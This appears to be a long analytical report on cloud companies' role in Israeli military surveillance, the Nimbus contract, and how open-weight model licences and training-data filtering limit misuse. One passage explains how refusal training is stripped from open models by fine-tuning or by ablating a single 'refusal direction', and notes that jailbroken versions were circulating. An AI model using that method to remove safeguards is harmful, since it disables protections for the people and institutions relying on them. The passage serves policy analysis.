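On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling. Nobody involved opened the ministry's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. He wrote that these records supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", and he mentioned the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

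A cloud company's billing records show which customer is paying, how much data it stores, in which country, and whether it also pays for translation. At a common rate for compressed sound (128 kilobits per second), 11,500 terabytes would hold about 200 million hours of audio. Recording 1,000 suspects around the clock for three years would produce only about 26 million hours. If most of the data was audio from an intelligence unit, the volume alone would suggest that the unit was collecting calls in bulk.

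Billing records cannot show whose calls the unit recorded or why. The Decoder criticises the investigation for not establishing exactly what the military stored and how it used the material. To fill this gap, Microsoft asked the ministry to show that its use complied with the terms. This was sensible because Microsoft had promised not to read the ministry's files, but it has not disclosed the ministry's answer.

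Microsoft has good reason to promise not to open customers' files. A hospital or a foreign government would hesitate to rent storage from a company that did so whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But Microsoft could have checked its own bills and emails at any time since 2022 without opening customers' files. It found the breach only after The Guardian had published precise allegations. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access".

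Some people at Microsoft may have known more about the ministry's use of its systems than headquarters did. According to The Decoder, the Israeli business paper Globes reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough about that use. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, and several managers responsible for governance left, and Microsoft's French subsidiary temporarily took over the Israeli business. The Guardian reported that investigators had also looked at whether Israeli employees felt their loyalties were divided between Microsoft and the military.

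In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promises to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, but does not mention the departures. An engineer with an Israeli clearance might learn what a unit does with Azure and be legally barred from telling a manager in Redmond. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face the same problem at the Pentagon.

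Microsoft also promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and its employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously. These steps could alert headquarters to misuse before the press reports it. Outsiders have less information. EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft on 7 May to publish the findings of its investigation, and the company released a summary. In December 2025 shareholders had rejected a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026).

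### What Microsoft cut off

Microsoft disabled "specified" Unit 8200 subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, but continued to do business with Israel's defense ministry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and in June 2026 Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with software, Azure cloud services and AI services that included translation. Another unit could therefore hold the same kind of subscription that Unit 8200 lost. If that unit began to process intercepted calls, Microsoft would again have to find out from its own records or from someone else.

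The rule Microsoft enforced covers more people than the red lines in the US military agreements. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", wherever they live. Anthropic's ban covered only mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's March clause covers only US persons and nationals. A US agency could record millions of calls between Palestinians without breaking either. Microsoft's rule is less clear on what counts as "mass", and the company's public statements on the case don't quote the clause it relied on.

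Microsoft acted only on surveillance, although its terms also prohibit using its services to harm people. Intelligence sources cited by The Guardian said the stored calls helped the military identify targets in Gaza. Microsoft's June summary makes no finding on whether the calls were used this way.

The Israeli military could combine material processed on Azure with its own targeting systems, which would make the material's use hard for Microsoft to monitor. One of these systems, Lavender, reportedly flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A source told +972 and Local Call that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military replied that such systems assist analysts and do not replace human decisions. Microsoft requires human oversight of its own AI services, but it could not observe an officer's 20-second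 check of Lavender's output, which would take place outside Azure.

### Where the recordings went

The cut-off probably came too late to affect the archive. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August story. Its intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to its questions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Some later coverage, such as Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, names Amazon as the reported destination, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings arrived there.

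Microsoft took 50 days to act after the story appeared. Suspending the unit on the first day would have cut off a military at war because of a press report that contradicted Microsoft's own review. A middle course would have been to freeze the archive during the investigation, so that the unit could neither add to it nor remove it, but it is unclear whether Microsoft's terms allowed this. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, has since complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Microsoft facilitated war crimes and obscured evidence of illegal data processing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.

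The suspension still deprived the unit of Microsoft's AI tools and forced it to rebuild its system elsewhere. It also seems to have made the ministry warier of relying on Microsoft. Globes reported that the ministry wants a smaller contract with the company when the current one is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and that its IT units have already shifted much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

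### The Nimbus contract

Israel signed the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon in 2021. The stated aim was to encourage ministries to move their information systems to the two companies' clouds, according to Responsible Statecraft.

At a conference in July 2024, the colonel in charge of the Israeli army's computing unit confirmed that the army was using cloud storage and AI from civilian companies in the war in Gaza. Her slides carried the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression in Israel's war on Gaza* (2024). A government procurement document requires two state-owned arms makers to use Amazon and Google for cloud computing, according to the same organisation's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*.

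Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that Google and Amazon may not restrict, suspend or withdraw the Israeli government's access to their services. This applies even if the government's use breaks the companies' own terms of service, according to the +972 article republished as Transcend Media Service's *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’* (2025). These terms are known from leaks. The Guardian obtained Israeli finance ministry documents that include a finalised version of the contract, and reporters also spoke to people familiar with the negotiations. This is better evidence than the single anonymous source behind most of what outsiders know about the wording of Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon.

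Such a clause settles which document prevails, as an ordinary order-of-precedence clause does, but it also takes away the supplier's main remedy. If Microsoft discovered that an Israeli agency was using its cloud to store every phone call in the West Bank, it could treat that as a breach and disable the subscription, whereas Google would itself breach the reported terms by doing so.

Israel insisted on this because its officials feared that a foreign court might order a shutdown, or that employees and shareholders might press the companies into one. That risk is hard to accept for a government that keeps its tax and health records on a foreign company's servers, whatever it does in Gaza. The fear proved well founded in 2025, when Microsoft faced the same kinds of pressure. Protesters occupied Smith's office, and a month later the company cut off a military unit. A narrower clause could have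 protected hospitals and tax offices while letting the suppliers suspend an intelligence unit, but the reported terms make no such distinction.

Google has described the contract differently. It told reporters in 2024 that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is not directed at sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. The first claim could be true under the leaked terms, because a contract can require a ministry to follow a policy and also bar Google from suspending the ministry for violating it. The second claim is harder to reconcile with a procurement rule that directs state arms makers to use Nimbus, although those companies also need computing for payroll and email.

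### The "winking mechanism"

The leaked documents also describe an arrangement for warning Israel about foreign investigations. Courts and police sometimes order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. Under Nimbus, a company that received such an order would reportedly send the Israeli government a small payment within 24 hours of handing over the data. According to Dawn, the amount would identify the country by its telephone code, so 1,000 shekels would stand for the United States (+1).

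If the coded payments work as described, they would make illegal surveillance harder for outsiders to detect. A prosecutor who secretly obtained evidence of it would lose the advantage of surprise, and the agency could move or delete the rest. Google and Amazon both deny evading their legal obligations. Their denial addresses the allegation about coded payments, but not whether they may suspend a customer that breaks their rules, since giving up that right in a contract is generally legal.

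### Photographs on Amazon's servers

*IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, a November 2026 Jerusalem Post article citing The Guardian, describes leaked documents about an Israeli military department that keeps a large database of photographs of Palestinians. In early 2024 the department reportedly told Amazon that it was uploading 3.5 million of the photographs to a data centre near Tel Aviv for a facial recognition project using Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. Soldiers had routinely photographed people at checkpoints, including people displaced by air strikes.

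The military reportedly used Rekognition to look for both suspected militants and hostages taken on 7 October 2023. Few people would object to the search for hostages, but it can require scanning the faces of many civilians. The same uploaded photographs could therefore be used both to rescue hostages and to track a population, and Amazon could not distinguish these uses by the number of photographs.

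An AWS spokesperson told The Guardian that the company has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. The Israeli military declined to discuss the contracts behind its operations when The Jerusalem Post asked about the report. Amazon's answer resembles Microsoft's position on customer content, but Microsoft's second review showed that a cloud company can learn a lot without seeing that content. If the department did notify Amazon of the upload and its purpose, Amazon would not have needed to search its billing records to find out. But under the reported Nimbus terms, Amazon could not have suspended the service whatever it found, so it would have had little reason to look.

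### Complaints to European regulators

Microsoft remained free to act partly because it was never part of Nimbus. It was also more exposed to European law, since the Israeli data was stored in the Netherlands and Ireland. Google and Amazon had agreed to build data centres in Israel, which leaves government data less exposed to foreign regulators.

On 7 December 2026 the campaign group Ekō and the Dutch organisation The Rights Forum asked the Netherlands' data protection authority to investigate Microsoft, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). Their evidence includes internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower, which reportedly link data at a Microsoft site in Middenmeer to a smartphone app that the Israeli government runs and Palestinians use. If that is right, Microsoft's suspension of one unit's subscriptions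 left other Israeli government data about Palestinians on its Dutch servers. This data may be quite different from intercepted calls, and the regulator has not yet ruled on whether anyone broke the law.

On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second letter warning that its remaining contracts probably contribute to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The letter has no legal force of its own. The Dutch regulator can demand records that Microsoft will not give to journalists, and it can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for some breaches of EU privacy law.

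## Open-weight models, where the limit rests on a licence

Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's subscriptions because the services ran on Microsoft's own servers. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot cut off a user this way, because anyone can download an open-weight model, copy it and run it on their own computers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The developer also cannot see how people use it. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* says that downloaded weights give Meta "no usage signal".

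### What users can do with the weights

The largest open models still need expensive hardware. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026, and its smallest official version takes up 626 GB and needs at least four or eight data-centre processors, depending on the processor type (Cornelißen, 2026, *Amazon Ergo*). But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running a large model on two linked Mac desktop computers, which a police station could house. Meta's much smaller Muse Glimmer needs only a single graphics card, which would fit in a truck or a patrol boat. An army could therefore use it for edge deployment, which OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement rules out.

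Developers train many open-weight models to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this training. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples in which the model complies. Arditi and colleagues demonstrated another in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They recorded a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, calculated the average difference, and edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce that pattern. This largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing, with little damage to their other abilities. Ergo's licence forbids users to bypass its safeguards, yet a day after Ergo's release, Cornelißen reported that altered versions were already circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

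Some models hardly need altering to help with harmful tasks. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A developer can keep control of a model by not publishing its weights. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta withheld the weights of its Muse Spark model earlier in 2026, citing safety concerns, and later promised to open a version of it. Meta gave the open version additional safety training, which should limit misuse by people who run the model as published, but not by those who remove the training.

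Publishing weights still has good reasons behind it. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to a supplier, and a military can use a model that no supplier can switch off or quietly change. One of the Pentagon's main worries about Anthropic was that it might do either.

Open models are also close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on a general index of ability. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, an agency that Anthropic turned away would wait only about three months for a comparable model that Anthropic does not control.

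### Licences with and without use restrictions

Once the weights are public, the developer's rules depend on the licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use the software for any purpose if they keep the required notices. The standard definition of open source, set out in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), prohibits discrimination against "fields of endeavor". A licence that bans military use therefore isn't open source, even if anyone can download the model. Some developers write their own licences, but these may restrict commercial use without covering surveillance or weapons.

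Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets people use the model "without restriction" as long as they obey "applicable laws and regulations". Its other conditions protect Moonshot's revenue and brand. A company with over $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, and very large products must display the Kimi K3 name. Neither condition applies to internal use. A spy agency that runs K3 on its own computers therefore has permission for any lawful use, the term the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic. This includes monitoring the whole population if the agency's national law allows it.

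Amazon's licence for Ergo has a rule on high-stakes decisions, which requires users who apply the model to credit, medicine, staffing or law to provide human oversight, test the system and inform the people who use it. Amazon states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Cornelißen interprets this as leaving the risk with whoever builds such a system, which is weaker than forbidding it.

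DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has moved away from use restrictions. Its older model licence prohibited military use "in any way" and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has neither rule. OpenAI similarly released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and asked users in a short usage policy to obey the law. That policy does not include the red lines OpenAI announced six months later.

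| Model and release date | Licence | Weapons | Surveillance | High-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Meta's own | No "military, warfare" uses | No "espionage"; no inferring private facts about people without a legal right | No human-review rule; a ban on unlawful discrimination |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | MIT | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Apache 2.0 and a short policy | Obey the law | Obey the law | Obey the law |
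| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Moonshot's own | Obey the law | Obey the law | Obey the law |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | Amazon's own | None reported | None reported | Human oversight, testing and notice |

These licences cover a large share of use. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

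### Llama and the Chinese military

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 2. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters also found a paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", which meant processing large amounts of data to support police decisions.

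Llama's licence banned military use, and Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It added that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. This was a fair point about ChatBIT's military value, since Llama 2 was more than a year old and far from the best model available. But Meta also came close to admitting that the ban could not stop an army from using Llama. Meta had no way of detecting the breach itself, and the public learned of it because the researchers published their work.

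Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced its exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. It soon extended it to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions. Meta had probably planned the exception before Reuters published, because three days is very little time to line up more than a dozen partners.

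One of those partners, Scale AI, fine-tuned Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a product for tasks such as planning military operations. The Chinese researchers had done much the same thing technically, but they breached the licence because they didn't have Meta's permission. A licence can restrain a company like Scale AI, an American defence contractor with lawyers and a reputation to protect, which wanted permission before it built on Llama.

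Meta has since released a model, Muse Glimmer, without any such ban. The 30-billion-parameter model came out on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Futurum Group notes that Llama's acceptable use annex is gone and attributes the change to manufacturers' reluctance to build products on a licence with conditions attached. The institute that broke Llama's licence to build ChatBIT could build a successor on Muse Glimmer without breaking Meta's terms.

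Meta returned to writing its own licence for the larger Muse Spark Open, released in October. The announcement mentions "limited commercial terms" but no ban on military use.

### Suing over a forbidden use

Meta itself would have to sue to enforce Llama's military ban. The Llama licence sends disputes to California courts. The Kimi K3 and Ergo licences don't name a court or a governing law, so the parties to a lawsuit might first have to argue about where to hold it.

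Meta would have little chance of enforcing its licence against the Chinese army in court. US courts generally cannot hear claims against a foreign state unless an exception applies, such as the one for commercial activity, and military research fits that exception poorly. A Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an American order against a military institute.

A private company is easier to pursue for breaching a licence, but the remedies are weak. Under the Llama licence, Meta can terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Meta would have trouble checking that the user had done so. It would also struggle to prove a financial loss, since it gave the model away.

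Copyright law could offer a stronger remedy, because a court can order an infringer to stop. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may infringe copyright. But in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the appeals court that covers California required a link between the broken condition and a right that copyright protects, such as copying. A ban on military use concerns what the model is used for, so a judge might treat a violation only as a breach of contract. Whether copyright protects weights at all is also unsettled, because US law requires a human author and an automated process generates the weights.

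None of this would stop the US government, because federal law lets a copyright owner claim money, but not get an injunction, when the government or a contractor acting with its authorisation infringes.

The best-known enforcement efforts concern copying. When the weights of the first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted or linked to them. American websites complied, but copies kept circulating. Meta responded publicly to ChatBIT with a statement rather than a lawsuit. If any developer has won a court order against a forbidden use of its open weights, the case has attracted little attention. Developers could also have sent private warning letters without any public record.

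Companies that host open models can do more to enforce limits on use than the developers can. Databricks, which rents out Moonshot's Kimi models, reserves the right to suspend a customer immediately. Moonshot could also write use restrictions into the separate agreements that large hosts must sign. Interconnected argues that these agreements expose Moonshot to American law, so the US government could also apply pressure. But a customer who loses access can switch to another host. Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter in July, and a government with its own data centre can run the model itself.

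### Leaving material out of training

A developer can also weaken a dangerous ability before release by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. The ability then stays weak even if someone removes the model's refusals. Strengthening it requires further training, which takes suitable data, computing power and skill.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best evidence that this can work. Researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained models from scratch and then tried to teach them what had been removed. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words), and in all but one comparison they held up better than models with other safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied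 in the prompt, so a search tool could provide some of what had been filtered out.

Moonshot later tried a narrower version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

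Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. To succeed, a model had to run code of its choice on the target within three attempts. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed in three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more times. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts, against 54% for the other version. With five attempts per task, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and some may be beyond the model however often it tries, so the true gain from extra attempts would be smaller.

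Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing an open model that extended what AI can do in hacking. It argued that defenders benefit from open access, for instance when they check old code that nobody has reviewed. But DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin, so an attacker could already download a better hacking model than the one Moonshot released. The cuts therefore lowered the best open score in this comparison by only about five points.

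Moonshot's case differs from *Deep Ignorance* partly in timing, because Moonshot began with a model that had already completed its basic training. The subject also matters. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous appears in a fairly small body of specialist text, and a model can lack it and still do ordinary tasks such as writing emails well. Hacking depends heavily on general programming knowledge, so a model that understands how a program manages memory already knows much of what it needs to break it.

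Surveillance depends on even more ordinary skills. The search of a million phones needed only a program that times stops and matches locations to names. Delivery companies use the same kind of program to measure how long their vans stop, and banks match lists of names and addresses every day. If a developer removed all the training data that teaches a model to summarise messages, translate calls or match records, the model would be of little use to customers.

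Target recognition for weapons is a little more specialised, and a developer could leave labelled pictures of tanks and missile launchers out of the training data. That would hinder an amateur more than an army, which has its own pictures and can fine-tune the model on them, much as the ChatBIT researchers did with military dialogue. Filtering works best against people who lack the removed material, which governments usually have.

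Leaving material out of a model's training data would not prevent misuse in high-stakes decisions. A model that can compare two job applications can rank 500, and the breach is the employer's failure to check the ranking.
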